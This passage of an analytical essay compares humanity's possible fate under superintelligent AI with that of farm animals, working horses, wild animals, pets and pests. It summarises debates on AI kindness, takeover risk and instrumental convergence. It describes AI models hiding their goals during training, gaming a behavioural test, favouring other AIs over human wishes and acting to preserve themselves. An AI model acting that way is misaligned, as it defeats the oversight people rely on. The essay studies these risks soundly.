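| Pets | About a billion dogs and 600 million cats, including strays | People enjoy their company | An AI looks after humans but decides how they live |
| Pests | People kill them where they are a nuisance | Killing them was easier than putting up with them | An AI removes humans who could interfere with its plans |

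### Animals that people use

People want to eat chickens, which keeps the species safe from extinction but also causes most of the birds' suffering. Humans could end up in this position only if an AI wanted something from them that it couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any such thing exists. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, they point out that a human and a chess program playing together now do worse than the program alone, and that doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often make worse diagnoses than the AI does.

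Even an AI that wanted something humans produce might not want the humans who exist now. Another page on the site, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, describes an AI that values the kinds of truths people tend to express. Today's people would take more resources to feed than other possible sources of those truths, so the AI would do better to breed or build something else. Chicken farmers similarly replaced the birds of 1957 with ones that grow three times as fast. Being farmed looks like the least likely of the five outcomes for humans, though it could well be the worst.

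The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* considers human domestication far more plausible than extinction, but it compares this domestication to our dependence on roads. Fast roads brought trade and jobs, which outweighed the objections of the neighbourhoods that planners cut through. So many people now depend on the roads that even the most damaging ones are hard to remove, although more than 350,000 Americans died on the roads in a decade. People could come to depend on AI systems in the same way without any AI having planned it.

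### Working horses

*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a US government report, describes how farmers gave up their animals faster as tractors improved. The number of horses and mules fell by 44% from 1920 to 1940, by 46% from 1940 to 1950 and by 57% from 1950 to 1958. Over the whole period, it dropped from almost 26 million to under 3.4 million.

Tractors were faster, and a 1943 study in the South found that using them instead of mules cut the operating cost of some tasks by up to half. Animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms, where a tractor wasn't worth buying. But even of the farms that still worked their animals in 1956, about two-thirds used them fewer than ten days a year.

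Part of the decline was painless, since farmers bred fewer foals. But slaughterhouses also turned many unwanted animals into food, mostly for dogs and cats. This happened to 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, and to nearly half in 1956. American horse numbers were lowest in the 1970s and then slowly recovered, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. Most horses are now kept for riding and sport, so the recovery is due largely to people's enjoyment of them and hardly at all to farm work.

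Economists often object that people won't lose their work to machines as horses did, because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 50 meals in an hour, and a person can produce 1 design or 5 meals. The AI gives up two designs for each meal it makes, so it gains by trading the person one design for each meal instead. The person also gains, because an hour spent making meals brings in five designs, while an hour spent designing produces only one.

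The principle is correct, but it doesn't imply that the person will earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* illustrates this with the decline in the number of horses. If a horse's work is worth $100 a year once tractors arrive and keeping it costs $150, the farmer will get rid of it, even though it could still do useful work.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives better reasons for optimism. It argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise, and that the people who own the AIs will spend some of their profits on things other people make. Horses, by contrast, did not own the tractors that replaced them. The essay presents this only as a plausible argument from history, not a mathematical deduction. It also assumes that humans will go on owning the AIs, which would be in doubt with a superintelligence.

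### Wild animals

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while the combined weight of humans and their domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. A press release from the Weizmann Institute, where the researchers work, puts the wild total today at 60 million tonnes.

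Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that livestock and pets make up 59% of current mammal biomass, humans 36% and wild mammals 5%. Cattle alone outweigh humans. The figures are rough because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and have to model the rest. But the counted species account for much of the weight, and Our World in Data is confident that the true wild share is far below 10%.

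Whalers and hunters killed many of these animals deliberately. But people also cleared forest and grassland for crops and livestock, and the animals that lived there starved or failed to breed. Few of the people who cleared the land had anything against wild animals, and many were fond of them.

Extinction figures are a poor measure of how much wildlife has been lost. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, although only about 2% of their species have gone extinct. Similarly, a prediction that humanity will survive the arrival of superintelligence could be correct even if most people alive at the time died.

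### Pets and pests

Pets do best of the five groups, because people enjoy their company and will pay for it. But owners decide what their pets eat, whether they breed and often when they die. Breeders have given pugs flat faces that appeal to people but make it hard for the dogs to breathe. American shelters put down roughly 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024.

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this wouldn't be lucky. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider their interests. A dog with a kind owner is still dominated, because the owner has that ability. Citizens can be free under a powerful government because they can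 challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

Sparrow argues that even if a well-designed AI would never want to harm people, it could still do so if it wanted to, so people would depend on its goodwill and have reason to flatter it. He concludes that research likely to lead to superintelligence should stop. His argument supports the worry about control in Russell's gorilla problem, but it has no bearing on how likely an AI is to be kind. Many people would also accept a Labrador's dependence on its owner if the alternative was a farm horse's life.

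People kill pests because the pests get in the way and killing them is the easiest remedy. In doing so, people sometimes misjudge their own interests. In 1958 China's government had people kill sparrows for eating grain, and the insects that the sparrows would have eaten then damaged the crops. Humans would be a nuisance to an AI if they might switch it off or build a rival to it, so they would be most like pests early on, while they could still do those things. Once an AI was too powerful to stop, it would have less reason to attack humans, and their position would be closer to that of wild animals.

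### Who is domesticating whom?

One reason to reject the comparison is that humans design and train AI, whereas no animal designed humans. AI also did not inherit selfishness, as humans did, from ancestors who competed to survive and reproduce.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AIs. It requires only that individuals differ, that some of the differences affect how many copies or offspring they leave, and that the offspring inherit them. Competing AI systems meet all three conditions, so Hendrycks expects selfish and power-seeking ones to spread. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders killed dogs that bit people, or didn't breed from them, and many breeds became meek. The result depends on who selects. Companies currently decide which AIs to develop and release, so this comparison puts humans in the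 breeders' position and AI in the dogs'.

Competition between companies needn't make AI unsafe. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because governments set strict rules and passengers avoid airlines that crash. Boudry and Friederich accept that engineers understand AI systems far less well than aircraft. They compare AI development to plant breeding before anyone knew about genes, when a new variety of potato could turn out to be poisonous.

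They also warn that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders deliberately produced vicious dogs, and an army could likewise select AIs for their ability to kill. AIs would become feral if they began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing time. The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

Their argument deliberately leaves aside another worry, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so an AI could seek power even if nothing like evolution had made it selfish. Even an AI that only wanted to make titanium cubes would have a use for a country's land and resources. It would also have a reason to behave well during training and hide what it wanted, which dogs could not do because they did not know what breeders were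 selecting for. The comparison with dogs is therefore a better answer to Hendrycks's argument about evolution than to Bostrom's about instrumental convergence.

### An AI wouldn't need to eat anyone

Factory farming exists because people like meat, but an AI would have no appetite for meat and no need for human leather or milk. This is a good reason to doubt that it would farm humans, but it could still displace them without wanting to eat or harm them, as in the scenario that Soares described.

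AIs need electricity, chips, power stations and factories, and land to put them on. If AI-run industry covered 1% of the world's land and doubled every two years, it would cover half the land in a little over eleven years and all of it two years later. The growth rate is invented, but any steady doubling would eventually cover all the land. An AI could harm people this way without ever deciding to, if it kept building and gave too little weight to the people who live where it builds.

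An AI with no use for humans would also have one fewer reason to keep them alive. People look after the land that feeds their cattle because they want beef, but they have no such motive to look after the land that feeds tapirs. If an AI neither cared about humans nor wanted to eat them, their position would be more like that of tapirs than that of farmed animals.

### It learns from human writing

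Today's leading AI models learn largely from human writing, much of it about what humans want. Farm animals have never had that sort of influence over farmers. A model trained this way might absorb most of those writers' belief that human lives matter a great deal.

But the same writers mostly accepted that humans may use less intelligent animals as they like, and an AI could draw different lessons from this. Learning that humans come first would be good for people, but learning that one's own kind or more intelligent beings come first would be bad for them, because humans would be neither the AI's kind nor the more intelligent party. These lessons agree in almost every case people have written about, since humans were until recently the most intelligent beings around, so the text alone doesn't determine which one an AI learns.

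*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) cites experiments in which leading AI models seemed to put the preservation of other AI models above what humans wanted. This hints that AIs may favor their own kind over humans, as humans often favor their own kind over animals. Van Belle calls this a "brotherhood" mentality, but that may read too much into the results, because a model could protect another AI by imitating stories about loyalty.

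Van Belle also suggests training AI mostly on morally good material, with only as much violence and hatred as it needs to understand the world. This might help, but much of the writing that treats animals as things, such as a recipe for roast chicken, isn't hateful, so a filter for violence and hatred wouldn't remove it.

### Can humans bargain with it?

People who think a superintelligence would have no reason to deal with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and watching for smoke inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so she guesses that a colony would work for about $5 a day. It could clear up the crumbs in a small cafeteria for less than it costs to hire a cleaner.

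In her view, people don't make such deals because they can't talk to ants. Even a message as simple as "leave the kitchen and nobody will poison you" would benefit both sides. An AI can talk to humans, so this obstacle wouldn't exist. The greater honeyguide, a wild African bird, supports her argument. It leads people to bees' nests, they answer it with special calls, and it eats the wax after they take the honey.

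Grace acknowledges that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans, since ants can do things that humans can't. She expects humans to remain useful in some niches for a while, as mules did on small tobacco farms.

Trade also protects the weaker party only if the stronger one can't gain more by force. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to pay people they can force to work, or pay for resources they can take. Suppose an AI makes $9 a day by trading with a farmer, but could make $1,000 a day by covering the farm with solar panels. The AI earns more by trading with the farmer than by ignoring him, but it would earn far more by taking the farm.

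Yudkowsky gives a human example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Europeans could talk to Native Americans and traded with them, but they often wanted the land more than anything its owners could sell them. Slave owners could also talk to the people they enslaved, and did so mainly to give them orders.

Language gives humans some protection that other animals lack. Humans can make threats and promises, appeal to an AI's stated principles and play one AI off against another. On Hume's account of justice, these abilities protect people only while they can help or hurt the stronger party. That gives people a reason to bargain early and to get commitments that an AI couldn't drop once it no longer needed humans. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence keep such a commitment.

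### The Shepherd Test

If the way a powerful being treats weaker ones reveals its character, we might be able to test an AI before humans are at its mercy. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney of IBM Research propose judging an AI by how it behaves towards less capable agents. They call this the Shepherd Test, because a shepherd looks after a flock, controls it and sometimes kills a sheep.

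Their example is a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that wants to recharge. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the household runs. Observers would see whether it frees the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, keeps the pet away from the charger or uses the toy to block sunlight. They would also ask it to justify its actions.

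The test gives an AI four scores between 0 and 1, for how much it uses weaker agents for its own ends, how far it controls them, how much it helps them without benefiting itself, and how much it prioritizes its own survival. To pass, the AI has to reach a threshold on every score. Bouneffouf and colleagues say that the thresholds for use, control and self-preservation should be well above 0.5, while the one for care should be in a middle range. They give no exact numbers, so the ones below are invented.

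| | Use | Control | Care | Self-preservation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | |
| Ruthless AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Pass |
| Gentle AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Fail |

An AI that passes therefore treats weaker agents roughly as humans treat animals, which most people would consider a reason to switch it off. Yet the paper also says that such an AI would recognize and avoid the danger of "domesticating" humans, and suggests that regulators might certify AIs as "Shepherd-compliant". The formula supports neither idea, and it leaves out moral justification, which the paper calls crucial.

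A better version of the test would reward care and penalise exploitation, but it would still assume that an AI treats humans as it treats simpler machines. Humans are not consistent in this way. Watching a family with its dog would tell you very little about how that family treats pigs. As far as anyone knows, a toy robot feels nothing, so an AI that leaves one broken on the floor may simply have understood that. An AI that realised it was being tested could also be nice to the toy until the test was over. Bouneffouf and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that any version of the test predicts anything.

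### Kindness as insurance

Van Belle instead asks how an AI might expect its own superiors to treat it. A more capable successor could overtake a superintelligence, so the superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its successor would treat it the same way. Van Belle calls this "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity, and describes it as a special case of the Golden Rule.

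The paper lists eight principles that a superintelligence might follow, with a confidence rating for each. Reciprocity is rated "high", but so is speciesism, under which the AI would put its own needs above those of humans. The idea that more conscious beings are more moral, which is close to Sumner's view, is rated "low". Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list and that the ratings are subjective, meant mainly to start a discussion.

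The principle can be written as a condition. An AI has a selfish reason to be kind to humans if

p × b > c

where p is how much its kindness raises the chance that its successor will be kind to it, b is what that kindness would be worth to it, and c is what kindness to humans costs. If kindness costs 1 unit and good treatment by a successor is worth 100, then p has to be more than 1%.

So the principle could work even if the AI thought its example had only a small influence. But it's hard to see why p should be above zero. Once the successor is in charge, it gains nothing by rewarding the older AI's past kindness to humans. The successor might be kind because it hopes its own successor will be kind to it, but that next AI would need a reason too. If some AI expects to be the last in the line, it has no selfish reason to be kind. The one before it, foreseeing this, has none either, and the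 same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, including the one deciding what to do about humans. The AIs have a selfish reason to be kind only if none of them can be confident that it's the last, or if they think so much alike that each one's choice is evidence of what the next will choose.

An AI would also seem to have a more direct way to protect itself than being kind to humans, since it would probably help to design its successor. It could try to make the successor care about it, or refuse to build one. And even if the AI were kind to humans to protect itself, they would be in danger again as soon as it thought it was safe from being replaced.

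Human behavior already provides a test of the principle. Many people expect a superintelligence within their lifetimes, and Van Belle thinks it may judge humanity partly by how people treat other species. If people reasoned as the principle says an AI would, they would be treating chickens better in the hope of being treated well themselves, but few seem to have changed what they eat for that reason.

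## Would a very small amount of kindness be enough to protect humans?

An AI with no use for humans and nothing to fear from them might still spare them because it cared about them slightly. In the earlier model, someone avoids a harm only when w × h > c. An AI that controlled the whole Solar System might give up so little by leaving humans alone (c) that even a tiny concern for them (w) would be enough.

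Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the usual method of training AI models on human feedback, made this argument in a 2023 online exchange with Nate Soares. Soares had argued in an essay that concern for all kinds of beings is a feature of human values that an AI wouldn't acquire automatically. Christiano accepted that, but objected to the impression the essay gave that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms.

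### A millionth for weak creatures

Christiano measures kindness by the share of resources an agent would spend on giving existing weak beings what they want for themselves. Someone who keeps cows because they make a meadow look prettier isn't being kind in this sense. Christiano thinks people care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, and kill cows only to achieve something else that matters to them. He considers it safe to say that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on what weak creatures want, although cows would get only a small part of that.

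A rough calculation supports him. The world economy produces about $115 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is $115 million. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals alone takes in more than $300 million a year. Much of that money helps cats and dogs. Some of it pays for neutering, which the animals don't choose, but humanity as a whole surely spends more than a millionth of its output on kindness to animals.

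Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to think there was about a 90% chance that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources in this way. He found their confidence strange, since humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, spend at least a million times that share.

He also gives a reason to expect a little kindness in other minds. People have a jumble of desires that vary from person to person and often conflict. The more jumbled an AI's desires are, the more likely one of them is a wish to help weak beings. Acting on such a small wish would use almost no resources, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it. Suppose two equally large groups of AIs compete, and one grows a trillionth more slowly in each generation because it uses that share of its resources to help humans. It would take nearly 700 billion generations to fall to half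 the size of its rival.

### Is one kind species enough evidence?

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on many accidents, including empathy, religion and the need to trade favours. Christiano counts about ten such factors and thinks the length of the list supports his own case, because if many separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have had a few such influences of their own.

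How likely a new kind of mind is to be kind depends heavily on how the factors combine. Suppose there are ten, and the mind has an independent 50% chance of having each one. If any one of them is enough to produce some kindness, the chance that the mind has none is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But if kindness requires all ten, the chance that it has any is about 0.1%. Christiano thinks the factors add up. Human evidence is mixed. Plenty of atheists are kind, so religion doesn't seem to be necessary, but the example of psychopaths suggests that a ready emotional response to other people's pain might be.

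Another objection is that kindness to strangers and animals is a misfiring of instincts that evolved for looking after babies and relatives, and an AI has no relatives. Christiano replies that training could misfire similarly, since companies reward AIs for doing things people like and for seeming kind. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce desires that only loosely resemble kindness, much as an appetite that evolved for scarce, rich food now makes people want ice cream. Christiano points out that weaker pressures than such training made humans kind well beyond their families.

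A sceptic can also object that humans are just one example, and that they may have picked a trait they happen to have. A species that loves music might convince itself in the same way that all minds love music. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake, because humans would be asking about music only because they like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the species had no kindness of its own, so humans didn't choose the question to suit themselves. This seems right, though it still leaves only one example.

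The last objection is that a mind could want countless things, so kindness should make up far less than a trillionth of what a randomly chosen mind wants. Christiano answers that this reasoning would have led to the same prediction about humans, and the prediction would have been wrong. The reasoning could still be right about AIs, since training isn't evolution, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why it fails for humans, the one case people can check.

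The objection that Christiano found most persuasive concerns timing. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, and it has had little time to act on them since they became clever enough to see when kindness doesn't benefit them. Companies, however, keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter. For instance, if a company rewarded an AI for its profits in a simulated market, and the AI could make more money by cheating weaker traders, enough training might remove any reluctance to cheat. Christiano thinks the objection works only if kindness is a real handicap during training.

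He concluded that such arguments might bring the chance that an AI has a little kindness down to about 50% or somewhat lower, but not close to zero.

### How much sunlight would a trillionth buy?

Even a trillionth of the Sun's output is a lot of energy. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* discusses an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a swarm of satellites that captures all its light. If the shell had no gap, Earth's surface would freeze within months. To prevent this, the AI would have to give up the sunlight that normally reaches Earth.

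That amount is easy to calculate. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun (d), and Earth blocks a disc with its own radius (r). Earth's share is therefore

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² = (6,371 km ÷ 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of that would be $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

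| Share of the Sun's output | Power (trillion watts) | Compared with Earth's sunlight | Same share of $170 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A millionth | 383 million | 2,200 times as much | $170,000 |
| A billionth | 383,000 | 2.2 times as much | $170 |
| Earth's sunlight | 174,000 | the same | $77 |
| A trillionth | 383 | 0.2% | 17 cents |
| Enough to power 8.2 billion human bodies | 0.8 | 0.0005% | 0.04 cents |

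An AI that devoted a billionth of the Sun's output to humans could leave Earth all its sunlight and have more than half of that billionth left over. With a trillionth, it could replace only one part in 450 of Earth's sunlight, so the forests and oceans would freeze. But a trillionth is still about twenty times as much energy as people use today, and it could keep the whole human population alive in sealed cities on a dead planet. If growing food under lamps turned just 1% of the electricity into calories, feeding everyone would take about 82 trillion watts, roughly a fifth of the energy available.

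Christiano draws the line in a similar place. At a trillionth part kindness, an AI might destroy people's bodies but keep records of their brains and run them later as simulations. At a billionth, he doesn't think anyone has to die.

These figures are for an AI with only one star. The Milky Way gives out at least twenty billion times as much light as the Sun, so a trillionth of the galaxy's light would be more than forty million times what Earth receives. An AI that had spread across the galaxy could easily leave Earth its sunlight, but it would have to decide whether to spare Earth long before then, while it was still building its first power stations and factories.

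Sparing Earth at that stage would mostly just delay an AI's expansion. One participant in the exchange estimated that using the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids instead might slow it by a month, and Christiano thought that was roughly right for keeping Earth habitable. If the AI plans to use its resources for ten billion years and values every year equally, a month's delay loses it about eight parts in a trillion of what it hopes to achieve. If it values each year 10% less than the year before, the same delay loses it 0.9%. Very slight kindness could therefore be enough for a patient AI to spare Earth, but an impatient one would need a great deal.

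Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault is sound, but it doesn't refute Christiano. After the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild it, which is more than a thousandth of $170 billion. That is millions of times the $77 in Yudkowsky's example, and Arnault spent it because he cared about the cathedral. Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the idea that an AI would spare Earth because the Solar System is large, whether or not it cared about humans, whereas Christiano argues that it might care.

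### What would it mean to give humans what they want?

Soares agreed that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in exactly the right way. But he thought most of the many ways to satisfy weak beings' preferences would turn out badly for those beings.

An AI might, for instance, grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful wishers would end up alive and well. Teenagers often have silly philosophies, and some would commit to one permanently if they could. It isn't clear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, or whether it would include letting the baby grow up. Musk's Labradors have the same problem, since many would eat themselves sick if their owners gave them all the food they asked for.

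Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would want to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship, rather than simply give them what they wanted. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to share more of his own values, he would choose that instead.

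Christiano replied that ordinary people trying to help notice when the other party hates what they are doing, and then try something else. Humans could tell an AI in plain language that they didn't want to die. Another participant added that a helper afraid of doing damage could leave the aliens alone. Soares answered that he was less worried about help that people would reject than about a series of changes that they would welcome at each step but that led to an outcome they would have hated at the start.

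Both have a point. An AI that cared at all about what people wanted would hardly overlook their wish to stay alive, so Soares's examples give little reason to expect it to kill everyone by misunderstanding them. The examples give much more reason to worry about what people would become under its care. Dog breeders, for example, produced the pug through many small changes that they considered improvements.

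In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the sort of kindness that would avoid this. Clippy is a nickname for an imagined AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks being nice involves responding directly to what others want. If some aliens don't want to die, that in itself is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. A nice agent also helps others on their own terms when it would give up little by doing so, and respects their boundaries so that they can run their own lives.

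An agent that only wants to fill the universe with its favourite pattern isn't nice in this way, even if the pattern is pleasant. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian who wanted only to maximise pleasure would, given enough power, have a reason to replace human bodies with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. By contrast, he imagines law-abiding neighbours who spend their spare money on paperclips and store them in the garage, which other people leave alone even if they think the paperclips are a waste.

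Carlsmith describes what human niceness consists of, but he doesn't predict that AIs will have it. Humans rarely show it to farm animals. A dairy farmer who installs a rotating brush for the cows to scratch themselves on is responding to something the cows want. But the same farmer usually takes away their calves within a day or so of birth, and many cows call for them afterwards.

### Would kindness survive reflection?

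Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, raised a different problem. Even if an AI of roughly human ability had something like kindness, which he considered plausible but unlikely, he expected its idea of kindness to break down as it became more powerful and thought harder about what kindness meant.

Habryka compares this to people losing their belief in gods. A person in the ancient world might have been shocked to learn that future people would do nothing for the gods and spirits. Modern people don't feel that they have abandoned part of their values, because they no longer think "god" describes anything real. Habryka suggests that an AI might similarly decide that "what humans want" was a confused idea, and drop humans from its moral circle without thinking it had become any less kind. Gwern uses the gods for a different argument, that people's moral circle has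 narrowed.

Even if the AI continued to care about other minds, it might see no reason to favour the ones that already exist. It could create new minds that it would rather be kind to. Habryka speculated that an AI trained on text might prefer minds that produce internet text much better than people do. He thought it more likely than not that he himself would end up giving no special weight to beings just because they are alive today.

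Christiano thought few people would agree, because treating existing beings and possible ones alike is typical of utilitarians but rare among everyone else. He also didn't believe that humanity would lose 99% of its kindness to existing beings if it had time to reflect. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought it implausible that most humans would, on reflection, want to kill people who wanted to go on living. Someone else argued that an AI with any kindness would foresee a horrifying result and avoid the kind of reflection that led to it. Habryka answered that the result wouldn't seem horrifying to the AI.

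Habryka's objection is hard to test because nobody has watched a mind reflect for long enough. The closest human examples don't clearly support it. Most people who become utilitarians still look after their own children, whatever their theory implies about children who could exist. But they also have human instincts and neighbours who would object if they stopped. An AI that could rewrite itself might lack both the instincts and the social pressure.

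### Why a small budget can fail

The record on farm animals suggests a simpler problem. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on helping animals, but far more on uses that harm them. At an assumed average of $3 a kilogram, the world's 374 million tonnes of meat are worth about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of the world's economic output. Groups that campaign for farm animals receive a few hundred million dollars, so people spend thousands of dollars on meat for every dollar they give to these groups.

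An AI could be in the same position. Suppose it has a trillion units of resources and sets aside a billionth of them, 1,000 units, for human welfare. Covering Earth with factories would bring in another 5,000 units for its main goal. The 1,000 units are too few to make up for forgoing those 5,000, so the AI builds the factories and uses the 1,000 units to shelter some of the people they displace. Humans lose their planet even though the AI uses the full billionth to help them.

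A small budget works much better when the weaker beings live somewhere nobody badly wants. There are now more than 1,000 mountain gorillas, up from about 620 in 1989, after conservationists paid for rangers and vets to protect them. Much of their forest is on steep volcanic slopes, and tourists pay well to see them, so protecting the gorillas costs little overall. Nobody could buy out the chicken industry so cheaply, because people want the chickens themselves. So of the five kinds of animal that humans might come to resemble, slight kindness most helps wild animals on land with few other uses. Christiano's condition was that the stronger party should have no important reason to kill, but an AI that wanted Earth's surface early on would have one.

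Very small desires could also be cruel. One participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth of some less attractive human desire, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising arbitrary power over others. Christiano said he was discussing only whether an AI would be indifferent to humans. He thought training was much less likely than evolution to produce spite, because spite wouldn't help an AI to score well. That is a reasonable guess, but the small amount of resources needed to keep humans alive doesn't by itself show that an AI would treat them well, since a trillionth of the Sun's output would also be enough to keep 8.2 billion people alive in misery.

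### Where each side moved

By the end, Soares had come to think it more likely that an AI with the wrong goals would keep the existing humans and alter them in some way it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument might justify a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 for this, but wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude. He also considered adding a footnote to his statements that he expected everyone to die, explaining that an AI might store people's minds and run them later, though he didn't find that prospect very comforting.

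Christiano changed his view less. He had agreed from the start that concern for others doesn't arise automatically, and he granted that training an AI for long enough in situations where kindness is a serious liability would eventually remove it. He and Soares did not resolve their disagreement over Soares's point about badly directed help. One reader said Christiano had persuaded them that kindness was somewhat more common among evolved aliens than the 5% they had assumed, but not that it was more common among AIs.

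Later writing shows the same division. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Soares and Yudkowsky, say the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is closer to Christiano's view. It suggests that if AIs care even slightly about human welfare, people will probably survive and could live well, but with a tiny share of the universe's resources and no way of ever regaining control. It places the remaining danger of extinction in the transition to that future. In a late November debate, published by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how relevant it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

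### Christiano's estimate of the danger

In the comment where Christiano defended the possibility of slight kindness, he also put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He added that a takeover would probably be an irreversible mistake even if it didn't. He thinks most of the danger would remain even if AIs cared a little about humans. The AIs might fail to coordinate with one another, people could die in the fighting during the takeover, or keeping humans alive might take a surprising amount of resources.

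He has since become more alarmed about how soon this could happen. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series of public talks on AI safety. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable.

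In 2023, Christiano estimated a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions. If that estimate still holds, a 50% chance of takeover within three years implies about a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of a takeover in that period that kills billions. Christiano didn't make this calculation, and he hopes governments will slow development enough to lower the chance of takeover.

A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, because otherwise a company that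 slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever stole its work.

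## How do today's AI models treat animals?

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, but researchers can test how today's AI models treat animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) point out in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that AI companies have given animals little attention when training their models. The companies work much harder on how models treat people. Tests involving animals therefore give some idea of how a model behaves towards weaker beings that its makers largely neglected in training.

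### What the models say

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 statements that express speciesist attitudes. In typical statements, someone praises a new pigskin jacket or looks forward to shooting pheasants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements and three people checked them. The researchers asked 17 models from six companies whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

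The models' judgments followed Western habits. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur but only 28% of those about meat. In a separate task, four models were asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. They refused about 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but mostly complied when it was a pig, cow or chicken.

The gap between 86% and 34% isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone can agree that wearing leather boots puts human interests above a buffalo's and still, like most people, find it acceptable. The statements are also in the first person, so condemning one means criticising the user, which a polite assistant may tend to avoid.

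More capable models did no better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 30% of the statements wrong, while its successors, versions 3.7 and 4, called 19% and 21% wrong. Each new version of Google's Gemini models called fewer statements wrong than the last. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score, just over half, though it was far from the strongest model in the test. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had no clear advantage. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 8 percentage points higher than its ordinary counterpart, but OpenAI's o3-mini had the second-lowest score.

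Seven models also took psychological tests designed for people. They scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on the Speciesism Scale, compared with about 3.6 for Americans, so their answers were a little less speciesist. But in a hypothetical choice between two sinking boats, they nearly always chose to save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than American adults show.

### The cleverer chimpanzee

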